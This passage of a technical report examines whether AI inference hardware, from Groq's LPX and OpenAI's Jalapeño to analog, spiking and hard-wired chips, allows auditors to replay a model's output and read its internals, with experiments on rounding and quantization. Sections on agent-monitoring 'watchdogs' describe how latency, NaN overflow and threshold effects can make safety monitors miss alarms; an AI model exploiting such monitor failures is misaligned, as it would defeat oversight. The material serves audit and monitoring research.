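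*Randomness in Neural Network Training*, an older study by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, found much higher overheads for whole training runs. They trained image and other networks on different types of accelerator. In the worst cases on three GPU architectures, determinism added 746%, 241% and 196% to the training time. The first of these means that training took about eight and a half times as long. They also found that random variation barely changed a model's overall accuracy but had a much larger effect on its results for some parts of the data. If few of the applications in the bank's training data came from self-employed people, for example, two training runs with equal overall accuracy might treat them quite differently. An LPU would not solve this problem, because Groq's current system is for inference only.

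The benefit for the bank's letter is also smaller than the graph-network results suggest, because a language model rarely uses atomic adds when it generates text. Its answers vary mainly with the batch, an effect that Shanmugavelu and colleagues did not study.

The first outside benchmark of the newer Groq hardware, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, measured speed. The hardware ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, at a median of 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000-token prompts. NVIDIA says tests by both companies confirmed "no loss of precision or model quality", but a chip could pass a quality test while giving slightly different bits on every run. The test conditions were also unusually favourable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the benchmark sent 50 requests one after another to a private server, while the competing services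 were handling other customers. A reproducibility test would need to repeat one request under varying load and compare the activations, or at least the token probabilities.

### Groq 3 LPX and the GPUs beside it

NVIDIA's current version, Groq 3 LPX, is a rack of 256 LPUs, each with about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, for a total of 128 gigabytes. The chips have no caches and, unlike many general-purpose processors, don't guess the next instruction (branch prediction) or run later instructions ahead of a delayed one (out-of-order execution). At one byte per weight, Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 of these chips, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000, or almost eight racks. One of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as 576 LPUs.

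The schedule covers communication as well as arithmetic. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) had already described a network of Groq chips controlled by software. In LPX, the compiler plans the cycle on which each piece of data leaves one chip and reaches another, so messages never compete for a link. The links correct for slight drift in the chips' clocks to keep all the chips on one virtual clock.

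Even when every operation is scheduled in advance, results can depend on the number of chips. LPX uses tensor parallelism, and in NVIDIA's example each chip calculates 320 columns of the output matrix and sends them on immediately. Each sum is then computed on a single chip, so adding chips need not change any bits. But large models commonly also split individual sums across chips, and then the number of chips affects the rounding. Asked what happens when a chip fails during a job, NVIDIA's Igor Arsovski said that users could resume from a checkpoint or reconfigure the hardware. If the new configuration divides the sums differently, the rounding can change, so the operator has to record when the reconfiguration took place.

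LPX often handles only part of a model, which is the bigger difficulty for replay. Its small memory suits it to decoding, while GPUs have the capacity for long prompts. NVIDIA (2026) describes software called Dynamo that classifies requests and distributes the work between the two. A reprogrammable chip connects the LPUs, which follow the timetable, with the GPUs, whose messages arrive at less predictable times. NVIDIA lists three ways to divide the work, and the auditor's task is different for each.

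- The GPUs can process the prompt and pass the cached vectors to the LPUs, which then write the whole answer. Any rounding difference in the cache affects every later token, so the auditor needs either an exact replay of the GPU phase or a saved copy of the cache.
- The GPUs can calculate attention while the LPUs calculate the feed-forward layers. Intermediate results cross between the racks many times for each token. The auditor then has to reproduce both kinds of arithmetic in alternation, and a discrepancy on the GPU side soon reaches the LPUs.
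- A small model on the LPUs can draft tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check. All the activations of the contracted model are then on the GPUs, and static scheduling does nothing to make them reproducible. The drafts still matter, because checking several tokens together can change the answer, as Khan and Kumar R found.

So "the letter was generated on deterministic hardware" could be true in all three cases but mean something very different in each. The operator would have to log which division it used for the request, along with the GPU software and batch shapes. These logs would be unnecessary only for a model that runs entirely on LPUs. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to fit in one rack, but the largest commercial models are not.

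### Jalapeño and wafer-scale chips

OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, uses part of the same idea. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a chip with 64 slices, each with its own section of external memory. One network carries data directly between the slices' registers, "with zero conflicts" according to OpenAI, and a second, slower network handles less common traffic. Software has more explicit control over where data is stored and where computation runs than it does on an NVIDIA GPU. However, these features don't schedule every cycle in advance, and OpenAI makes claims about predictable delays, speed and power consumption, but not about identical results.

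An auditor replaying a computation from Jalapeño may need only one type of hardware, because OpenAI intends the same chip to process prompts, draft tokens and verify them. But the auditor would need access to the chip or an exact description of its arithmetic. OpenAI designed most of the chip from scratch, and its engineers used AI models to improve circuits including the FP32 accumulator, which adds up products, so an emulator built for NVIDIA's tensor cores would have to be rebuilt for Jalapeño.

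When OpenAI changes the number of cores or the network in a new generation of its chip, engineers will have to search again for ways to place and schedule the work, and may change the order of addition as they do. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with NVIDIA's GPUs, where programs written for one generation will run on the next without changes. That helps programmers, but Cankaya's tests showed that the same software can produce different bits on two GPU models.

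Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which chipmakers normally cut into many chips. Fewer sums therefore have to cross between chips, but someone still has to decide how the wafer's many cores share a long sum. Cerebras's August 2026 presentation of its CS4 system, which has three wafers per rack, emphasized speed and memory bandwidth. Those figures, like Jalapeño's, don't measure whether a second run gives the same bits.

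Cerebras also agreed in July 2026 to combine its wafers with AMD GPUs, which would process the prompts while the wafers generate the answers. An auditor replaying a letter generated by such a system would have to reproduce the arithmetic of both companies' chips. Researchers have modelled AMD's matrix units in software, which would help reproduce the processing of the prompt but not the generation of the letter.

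### Running monitors on fast chips

NVIDIA also promotes LPX as hardware for running monitors, particularly those that check AI agents (models that act through software tools). A December 2026 post describes a "watchdog" that checks every user message, every exchange with an outside model and every tool call before it takes effect (NVIDIA, 2026). The watchdog uses decision models, which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", without generating text.

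According to a summary that accompanies the post, tests with cybersecurity companies found that the median delay for decisions by Gemma 4 31B was one eleventh as long on LPX as on the existing hardware. The P95 delay (which 95% of decisions do not exceed) was one twenty-sixth as long, and on LPX it was within 2% of the median. An NVIDIA language model generated the summary, and a notice on the page says such summaries may be incomplete. The summary also gives a factor of about 30 for another model, Clef 27B, which is not entirely consistent with the "up to 20x faster" in the post's introduction.

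The absolute times come from a weaker source, a Russian news article on Pravda.ru titled *ИИ-агенты перестают шифроваться*. It reports about 50 milliseconds per decision on LPX and 600 on GPUs, which it names as the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100. That is a ratio of 12, roughly in line with NVIDIA's 11. The two sources together imply that the slowest 5% of GPU decisions would have taken about 1.3 seconds or longer, more than twice the median.

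Those differences add up over an agent session, in which NVIDIA expects tens or even hundreds of decisions. If an agent had to wait for 100 checks in a row, they would take about 60 seconds at 600 milliseconds each, or five seconds at 50 milliseconds each. About five of the GPU checks would also fall in the slow tail. An operator who finds the checks too slow may check fewer actions or use a weaker monitor, so faster hardware could improve safety even if the monitor's accuracy stayed the same.

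The comparison still comes from a vendor, and it favors LPX. The H100 is two generations older than NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. At one byte per weight, Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 LPUs but would fit in the memory of a single H100. Much of the speed presumably comes from using so many chips with fast memory, and only the steady timing is evidence for static scheduling in particular. Response times can still vary when a monitor is busy, because each request's wait depends on how many are queued ahead of it.

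Smaller monitors can be fast without special hardware. AI Central's *The Decision Engine* lists vendors' figures of 38.8 milliseconds for Clef-flash, a model with about 9 billion parameters, and about 115 milliseconds for a 2-billion-parameter model from Amazon's cloud division on a consumer GPU. These figures aren't directly comparable with the LPX tests, because the time depends heavily on the length of the text. But they suggest that LPX is attractive mainly because it could run a larger monitor within the same time limit.

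A repeatable monitor would also be useful after an incident. If an agent made an improper payment that the monitor had scored just below the alarm threshold, an auditor would want to reproduce that score exactly. Static scheduling could help if the operator had archived the monitor's compiled program and input. However, NVIDIA's tests measured how long decisions took, not whether the probabilities were identical.

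Decision models of this kind judge what an agent reads and writes, not its activations, so they can run on separate chips. A probe needs access to the chips that run the agent. Probes already take little compute, so a faster chip saves very little time. On a statically scheduled chip, the activations are difficult to extract because the compiled program may not include a step to export them.

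## Laboratory evidence on analog, brain-inspired and hard-wired chips

GPUs, TPUs and Groq's chips calculate with digital circuits, so the same operations in the same order give the same bits. Analog chips do not guarantee this, because they calculate with electric currents, which always carry some noise. Brain-inspired chips may be digital or analog. For hard-wired chips, the main questions are about the fixed weights.

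If the bank's supplier used any of these chips, the auditor would have four questions. The answers for analog in-memory chips are based partly on measurements, while those in the other rows are inferred mainly from how the circuits work.

| Design | Can he read the weights back exactly? | Can he read intermediate values without disturbing or slowing the chip? | Does a rerun give the same bits? | Can another chip reproduce the result? |
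|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | No, each reading is an estimate | Only where the chip already converts them to digits | Not reliably | In accuracy, not in bits |
| Neuromorphic, digital | Yes, if the chip has a read function | Spikes, if the chip has spare capacity to export them | Yes, if designed for it | Yes, with the same design |
| Neuromorphic, analog | Often only the intended settings | Spikes, but usually not voltages | No | No |
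| Hard-wired, digital | The maker knows them, but an outsider may have no way to read them | Only where the designers built an output | Expected | Expected, on an identical chip |

### Multiplying and adding with currents

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires called a crossbar, and the chip applies the activations to the rows as voltages. The current through each device equals its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law), and the currents in each column add up (Kirchhoff's law), so each column's total current is a weighted sum of the activations. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) explains that this avoids most of the movement of weights between memory and processor.

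Within a column, all the currents add at once, so there is no reduction order to record, but there are other sources of error. A device's conductance never exactly matches the intended value (programming error). It also fluctuates (read noise), so *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) treats it as having a different value each time the network runs. Over weeks and years it changes slowly (drift). The converters that turn digital activations into voltages, and the resulting currents back into digital values, have a limited number of steps.

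*Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training* (2024) gives an equation for simulating such a sum. Without its scaling constants, it is

y = ADC( Σ (wⱼ + noise) × (DAC(xⱼ) + noise) + noise )

where DAC is the conversion to voltages and ADC the conversion back to digits.

Suppose three weights have target conductances of 40, 25 and 15 microsiemens (µS), and the activations are applied as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The correct total current is 4.0 + 5.0 + 1.5 = 10.5 microamps (µA). An 8-bit converter with steps of 0.1 µA covers the range from 0 to 25.5 µA. These numbers are invented, but the programming errors are realistic in size.

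| | Intended | After programming | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance at 0.1 V (µS) | 40 | 40.4 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Conductance at 0.2 V (µS) | 25 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Conductance at 0.1 V (µS) | 15 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Total current (µA) | 10.50 | 10.56 | 10.52 | 10.59 |
| Converter output (µA) | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 |

The two reads give different digits although the input, the weights and the software are the same. If the second total had been 10.54, the converter would have returned 10.5 both times. A coarse converter hides some of the noise, much as rounding to BF16 hides some discrepancies on a GPU. When the noise does change the converter's output, the auditor cannot recreate it, because nobody recorded how each conductance fluctuated while the model wrote the letter.

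### How large the errors are

Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads and Energy*, measured these errors in an experimental IBM array of 10 × 8 devices. Each device contains a thin film whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline rather than glassy. The researchers programmed 18 different conductances ten times each, adjusting and remeasuring until each was within 2% of its target. When the array multiplied a matrix by a vector, its effective precision was just over 5 bits, compared with 3 to 4 bits for typical analog hardware.

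Five bits distinguish 32 levels, so the error is very roughly 3% of the range. Cankaya saw differences of that size between software versions on a GPU, but only after they had built up through a model's layers. An analog chip can introduce an error that large in a single multiplication.

Drift matters most for old letters. In the standard model, conductance falls in proportion to t^(−ν), where t is the time since programming. Syed and colleagues report a median ν of 0.006 for one version of their device. If such a chip produced a letter one day after being programmed, its conductances would typically be about 4% lower two years later. The chip could correct a uniform decline by scaling its outputs, but devices drift at different rates, so the weights also change relative to one another.

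An auditor could try to read the weights back by measuring every conductance. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) shows that longer measurements average out some of the noise in devices of this type. But the auditor would still learn only the current weights, not the ones the model used to write the letter.

The clearest evidence on reruns comes from *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-layer network that sorts 64-pixel images of arrows by direction. Its weights are capacitors whose sizes are fixed at manufacture. The researchers ran all 4,078 test images ten times on each of five copies of the chip. Each chip's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.14 percentage points across its ten runs, or about six images. The chips' average accuracies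 differed from the software version's by 0.84 to 2.18 points.

Individual answers were less stable than these averages suggest. Every chip gave the same answer as the software in every run for only 90.3% of the images. Each neuron on the chip compares two voltages and outputs a 1 or a 0. When a neuron gave the wrong bit, the predicted difference between the voltages was usually close to zero (below 30 millivolts in 89% of cases). Tokens also flip on GPUs when two candidates are nearly tied.

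### Language models on analog chips

Most analog experiments with language models have used small models. The studies reviewed in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran models of up to 8 billion parameters on a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory cells. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama-3 8B scored 74.8% on digital hardware and 51.2% with the analog chips.

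Another model, LLaDA-8B, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over many passes, beginning with those it is most confident about. Llama commits to each token immediately, so one wrong token affects all the later ones. Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing smaller diffusion models to commit to a token early or late. Committing later led to far fewer differences in the rest of the text. LLaDA also lost less of its digital score with more passes, 40.4% with 64 passes and 3.9% with 512, though answers took almost eight times as long with 512.

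These were hybrid tests in which only the large matrix multiplications ran on the analog chips. The noise was severe, equivalent to random errors of about 15% in each weight. In most simulations, the researchers drew one set of weight errors and kept it fixed for the whole test, to represent one programmed chip. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about how a model might differ between two chips, but little about whether one chip would give the same output if it were given the same input again.

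An auditor could in principle measure a chip's fixed errors and include them in a simulation. The auditor would also need to know where each weight is stored, because the cluster's software moves weights away from defective columns and records their new locations in a database.

### Reading activations from an analog chip

Wherever an analog chip converts a layer's output to digital values, software can copy them without touching the analog circuit. But *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where the analog-to-digital converters need more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. The paper's ideal accelerator would keep all activations analog and digitize only the final output. This would save energy, but it would also remove the intermediate digital values that a monitor reads. To get them back, engineers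 would have to add converters, and connecting a measuring circuit to an analog voltage can slightly change the voltage.

Raghav and colleagues included a debugging output for the 12 first-layer neurons on their chip. It shows only whether each neuron's final value was a one or a zero, not how close the neuron came to producing the other value.

A linear probe might need much less conversion. Since a probe is a weighted sum, a designer could store its weights in one extra column of the crossbar and digitize a single number. The probe's weights would then be subject to the same noise and drift as the model's.

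None of these studies ran a probe or a sparse autoencoder on an analog chip. The closest result is a figure in *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that compares a model's attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on the others, with and without analog noise. *ABNAT* uses attention to train more robust models, not to monitor them.

The effect on monitoring therefore has to be inferred from device physics. Read noise should make a probe's score fluctuate from run to run, and averaging over many tokens should reduce this. Programming errors should shift the scores differently on each chip, and averaging does not remove that shift. The operator might have to set the alarm threshold separately for each chip and reset it as the conductances drift.

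### Mortal computation

A model could learn to use a chip's quirks, which engineers usually treat as errors. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explored this idea in 2022 under the name "mortal computation". He started from the observation that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. The same weights work on any copy of the machine, so what the model has learned survives the loss of any one machine.

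If engineers give up the separation between software and hardware, they can use cheaper and more efficient hardware whose copies do not behave exactly alike. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a learning algorithm can work around the variations in each device. The resulting weights suit only the device they were learned on, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as Hinton puts it (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024).

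This would be a serious problem for audit by replay. *DiFR* (2025) notes that one exact rerun is enough on fixed digital hardware with deterministic software. With a mortal model, the auditor would need the original device, which might have drifted or continued learning since it produced the letter. A second device could learn to imitate the original's answers, but it would be a new model with different internal values. The auditor would have to rely on whatever the operator had saved at the time.

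Evaluation would also become harder. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out that developers could no longer simply copy such a program to millions of devices. If an operator had 1,000 devices, each would be a slightly different model, so a safety test of one would be weaker evidence about the others.

However, most current analog language models are not mortal in Hinton's sense. Engineers train them in software and add random noise during training, so that the finished model tolerates the errors of whichever chip it runs on. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) used this method, called hardware-aware training, to keep two small language models about as accurate under analog noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The same models can also run on low-precision digital hardware, which gives an auditor a stable copy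 for interpretability work, though its activations only approximate those on the analog chip.

Hardware-aware training lets a model keep its accuracy when it moves between chips, but it does not make the chips' results match bit for bit. Two chips could score equally well on a test and still produce different reasons in the bank's letter. Ulmann and colleagues are less optimistic about portability and say that a model needs at least some fine-tuning on the system that will run it, and may need periodic recalibration.

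One compromise is to leave the analog weights alone and train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) did this in simulation, with 6.7% weight noise, and tested the results under up to ten years of simulated drift. An adapter in digital memory would be easy to archive with each letter. But *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) presents a method for writing adapter updates to analog devices as well, and the auditor could not read those updates back exactly.

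### Chips that compute with spikes

The pulses on a neuromorphic chip, called spikes, are all alike. In a common design, each neuron keeps a running value v, often called its voltage even when it is just a number in memory. At each step, the neuron updates this value:

v ← λv + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here λ is a number slightly below 1, which makes old inputs fade, and sᵢ is 1 if input i has just sent a spike and 0 otherwise. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike and v returns to its starting value.

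Digital designs, such as Intel's Loihi, store v as an integer. The order in which spikes arrive within a step therefore doesn't change their total, unless the total reaches the largest number the chip can store and the chip cuts it off. If every neuron also finishes one step before the next begins, repeated runs of the whole network should give exactly the same result.

Analog designs, such as Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS, represent a neuron's membrane voltage, v, as a physical voltage in a circuit. Noise can delay or prevent a spike, which changes the input to other neurons. One missing spike can change the rest of the run, much as one changed token can alter the rest of a language model's output.

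A spike record lists which neurons fired and when. It is compact if most neurons are silent most of the time, but it doesn't show how close a silent neuron came to firing. If the firing threshold is 10, a neuron at 9.9 and a neuron at 2 look identical in the record because neither fires.

On a digital chip, an auditor with the weights and the starting state could calculate the missing values, because a neuron's incoming spikes determine its v, and could check one neuron without rerunning the others. On an analog chip, the same calculation would give only an estimate, but using the recorded spikes would still keep errors from spreading between neurons, much as teacher forcing does between tokens. If a neuron fired when its estimated voltage was far below the threshold, the auditor would have reason to suspect a fault or a false record.

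Spikes usually travel over a network on the chip, so exporting a copy of each one can use capacity that the computation needs. Even a complete record would not explain what any neuron represents. The bank's supplier would also first have to convert its language model into a spiking network, which would be a different model. These points come from the chips' designs, not from measured reruns.

### Weights built into the silicon

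Taalas, a company in Toronto, has hard-wired a much larger model than the Edinburgh arrow classifier. Its first chip, HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The weights are in mask ROM, memory whose contents are set during manufacture, according to Electronics For You. Bajic reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's announcement of the chip. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas (AMD, 2026) and completed the purchase on 17 November (*AMD-Aktie*, 2026).

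Fixed weights should make it easier for the auditor to establish which model wrote the letter. On a GPU, he needs evidence of which weights file was in memory at the time. An HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, so he could start by confirming that the operator used a genuine HC1. He could also keep a spare chip as a reference copy that the operator cannot alter. If the arithmetic is digital, as the number formats suggest, two identical chips should give the same bits for the same input and settings. Bajic's announcement covers speed, cost and power but includes no test of whether they do.

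Even after the auditor confirms the HC1, the operator could send the bank's requests to a different system. A very fast response would be some evidence that the HC1 handled the request, since few other systems can match its speed. AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs, so part of a future computation may run on ordinary programmable hardware, which confirming the chip would not cover.

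The model on the chip can also change. HC1 supports low-rank adapters, which modify a weight matrix W by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the matrices B and A of a rank-16 adapter together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. An adapter this small can still change how a model behaves. According to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, HC1 keeps fine-tuned weights in rewritable memory, so the auditor would need a hash of the adapter from the time of the letter.

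The name Llama 3.1 8B does not fully identify the model either. Taalas compressed the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPU versions. To reproduce the letter without the chip, an auditor would need a description of Taalas's arithmetic and the compressed weights rather than the published ones.

Activations could be harder to inspect on a hard-wired chip than on a GPU, where an engineer can usually change the software to save another value. If a hard-wired chip has no path for sending a value out, no one can read that value without redesigning the chip. Even with such a path, exporting one vector per layer would produce about 4.5 gigabytes per second at HC1's speed, assuming two bytes per number. Taalas lists high-speed input and output among the technologies its design avoids. A probe on a single layer would need only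 about 140 megabytes per second, so the designers could include one if they planned for it before manufacture.

Mistakes in the weights are also slow to correct. If the auditor found that the model penalized certain postcodes, the operator could try an adapter or filter the outputs, but it couldn't replace the weights with a software update. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that a new chip takes about two months to make. The operator would then have to install the new chips, and the auditor would have to keep an old one to replay the disputed letter.

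## Experiments on whether rounding and precision disturb readings of model internals

A rounding difference that leaves every word of the bank's letter unchanged can still alter the activations that produced it. How much this matters depends on how someone reads those activations. A probe only has to put one score on the right side of a threshold, so it may tolerate small errors. An explanation built from many separate SAE features could go wrong in more places. Researchers tested both methods in 2026 and found that probes were much more robust.

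### Rounding noise at the end of the prompt

The most direct test is *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026). Khatri ran three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, in FP32, BF16 and FP16, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and recorded activations at four depths in each model and four token positions (the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens). Khatri then trained 768 probes on two simple tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spam text messages from ordinary ones. Each probe was trained on activations from one format at a batch size of 4, then tested on activations from the other settings without retraining.

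Khatri measures relative distance, as Cankaya does in his comparison of software versions. This is the distance between two activation vectors divided by the length of the first, so 0.01 means a disturbance of 1%. The table shows the median relative distance at the last prompt token when only the batch size changed.

| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.013 |
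| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.010 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0000005 | Overflow | 0.0049 |

BF16 was about eight times noisier than FP16 because the gaps between its neighbouring numbers are eight times as wide. In both formats, a typical activation moved by two to four of these gaps. The zeros in the FP32 column may depend on the GPU. The two larger models did not fit on Khatri's usual L4 GPU in FP32, so those runs used an A100.

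For Gemma, changing the batch size in BF16 moved the activations slightly further than switching from FP32 to BF16 did (0.0049 against 0.0044). This can happen because an FP32 run has almost no rounding error, while two BF16 runs each have their own. If those errors were unrelated, the two BF16 runs would be about 1.4 times (√2) as far from each other as either is from the FP32 run. The measured ratio of 1.1 suggests that they share some of their errors.

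The noise grew little as it passed through the model, with deeper layers only about 1.6 times as noisy as the third layer. It also had no consistent direction, since activations from batches of 4 and 16 were no further apart than those from batches of 4 and 8.

### How often a verdict changes

A probe's accuracy can stay the same between two runs even when its verdicts on individual inputs change. If a spam filter corrects ten mistakes and makes ten new ones, its accuracy is unchanged, although twenty verdicts are different. Khatri therefore also measured per-example agreement, the share of inputs that get the same verdict from the same probe in both runs. These figures come from probes trained on FP32 activations at the final layer.

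At the last prompt token, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. When only the batch size changed, the rate was 0.14% in BF16 and 0.018% in FP16. In FP32, none of the 201,960 verdicts across all four places in the text changed. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three models had practically identical FP32 activations at the prompt, so those verdicts would not be expected to change.

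The model's output was less stable than the probe verdicts. The BF16 batch change altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, 15 times the 0.14% rate for probe verdicts. The model's top two tokens are often nearly tied, whereas the two groups the probes had to separate were usually far apart.

### Disturbed readings and changed inputs

More verdicts changed once the models started generating text. The next table separates inputs where the two runs produced the same tokens from inputs where they produced different tokens. In its first row, the texts diverged only after the probe had read the prompt.

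| Where the probe read | All inputs: verdicts changed | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Khatri concludes that the probe is robust to rounding but its input is not. Where the tokens matched, rounding disturbed the probe's reading but almost never changed its verdict. Where they differed, the probe was being applied to different text, and by the 20th token 12.9% of verdicts had changed.

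The different texts were no harder for the probes to classify. Changes at the 20th token also nearly balanced out, with 6,671 verdicts moving one way and 6,813 the other, so accuracy hardly changed. An operator tracking only accuracy would have seen a 0.31-point change and missed that nine times as many verdicts had changed.

The number format affected the probes mainly by changing the text. Changing the batch in BF16 gave 25% of the texts a different 20th token, compared with 3.6% in FP16 and none in FP32. Once the texts differed, between 12.5% and 15.8% of the probes' verdicts changed, regardless of what had caused the difference.

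The auditor of the bank's letter already has its text, so he can feed exactly those tokens through the model, and only the reading can be disturbed. In the closest comparison, a BF16 batch change with matching tokens, 0.28% of verdicts at the 20th token differed. This figure may overstate the effect of rounding, because Khatri compared the texts only at the four recorded places and would have missed a difference between those places. The auditor could therefore trust most probe verdicts without a bit-for-bit replay, but should be careful with any score close to the threshold.

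Live monitoring is harder because the batch can change what the model writes, and therefore whether the monitor raises an alarm. Khatri suggests either making generation batch-invariant or running the finished text through the model again under fixed conditions before probing it.

Film reviews and spam are easy tests. The better probe designs reached about 99% accuracy on spam when reading the prompt, so few messages were close to the threshold. Safety monitors have to classify harder inputs with very few false alarms. When Khatri allowed only 1% false alarms, the share of positive cases detected changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. This is encouraging, but only for these tasks. The batches were also small for a commercial server. A monitor that compares an activation with its nearest stored examples would probably be less stable than these probes, since about 5% of the ten nearest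 neighbours changed when the batch changed in BF16.

### When FP16 runs out of range

FP16 has lower noise, but its largest finite value is 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B produces activations beyond that limit. The chip stores these as infinity, and later operations, such as subtracting infinity from infinity, give NaN ("not a number"). In Khatri's FP16 runs of this model, every activation vector from the three deeper layers and every token score was NaN, for all batch sizes and datasets. Khatri excluded these runs from the results.

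Developers who had seen the problem before attribute it to how Gemma scales its initial token vectors, combined with large weights after normalization. The same model works in BF16, which has a much wider range of values.

An overflow that produces NaN could keep a carelessly written monitor from raising an alarm, because under the usual floating-point rules the comparison "NaN is greater than the threshold" returns "false". Khatri recommends that monitors check for NaN and return no verdict if they detect it. An operator would quickly notice a model that produced only NaN, but might miss an overflow that affected only a few unusual inputs.

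### Quantized weights and SAE features

Khatri changed the arithmetic but not the model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether SAE features are preserved under quantization, which changes the model's weights. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same text and applied the same SAE to both, one trained on the original model. Duan then compared the strength of each feature token by token.

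The comparison uses the Pearson correlation. If x is a feature's strength in the original model and y its strength in the quantized one, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

c = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The correlation c equals 1 when a feature's strengths before and after quantization rise and fall together exactly, and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a feature responds to postcodes and has strengths of 0, 0, 4 and 2 on four tokens. If quantization changes these to 0, 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.94. Duan counts a feature as surviving if c is above 0.9, as degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged below 0.5. The percentages cover only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens (5,688 features in Pythia-70M and 7,144 in Gemma-2-2B).

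Duan also measured perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

| Weights | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
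| INT8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| INT5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

In the most striking case, Gemma at INT7, perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 18.7% of the active features degraded. An operator who judged the quantized model by perplexity alone would miss this degradation. Most of the affected features were distorted rather than lost. Even at INT6, where almost half of Gemma's features counted as failing to survive, none had a correlation below 0.5.

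The improvement in perplexity needs some caution, because something in the setup may have made the original model perform unusually badly. Gemma's starting perplexity was 459 when Duan split the text into short blocks and 46 with longer context, both very high for a model of this size. Duan says the figures are not comparable with published benchmarks and does not explain the improvement. The improvement persisted in five samples of the text and with the longer context, so it was not a chance result. The short-block test was part of the same pipeline that supplied the SAE features, so any such problem could also affect the survival figures.

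Survival also depended heavily on the layer. At INT6, 99.95% of Pythia's features survived at layer 2, but only 62.4% at layer 4. This is probably partly because the activations at layer 4 have passed through more quantized layers. The layer-4 figure also depends on the survival threshold, and would have been 80% with a threshold of 0.8 and 44% with a threshold of 0.95.

Correlation also doesn't detect a proportional change in a feature's strength. If the strength fell by half on every token, its correlation with the original values would still be 1, but an alarm with a fixed threshold might no longer trigger.

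Duan only simulated simple rounding of the weights and kept the arithmetic in floating point. Commercial 4-bit methods round more carefully, and few operators would accept the perplexities in the bottom row. The INT4 figures are therefore weak evidence of how careful 4-bit quantization affects features. Duan also didn't train new SAEs on the quantized models. New SAEs might have found clear features where the old ones gave unclear readings.

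### Quantized weights and probes

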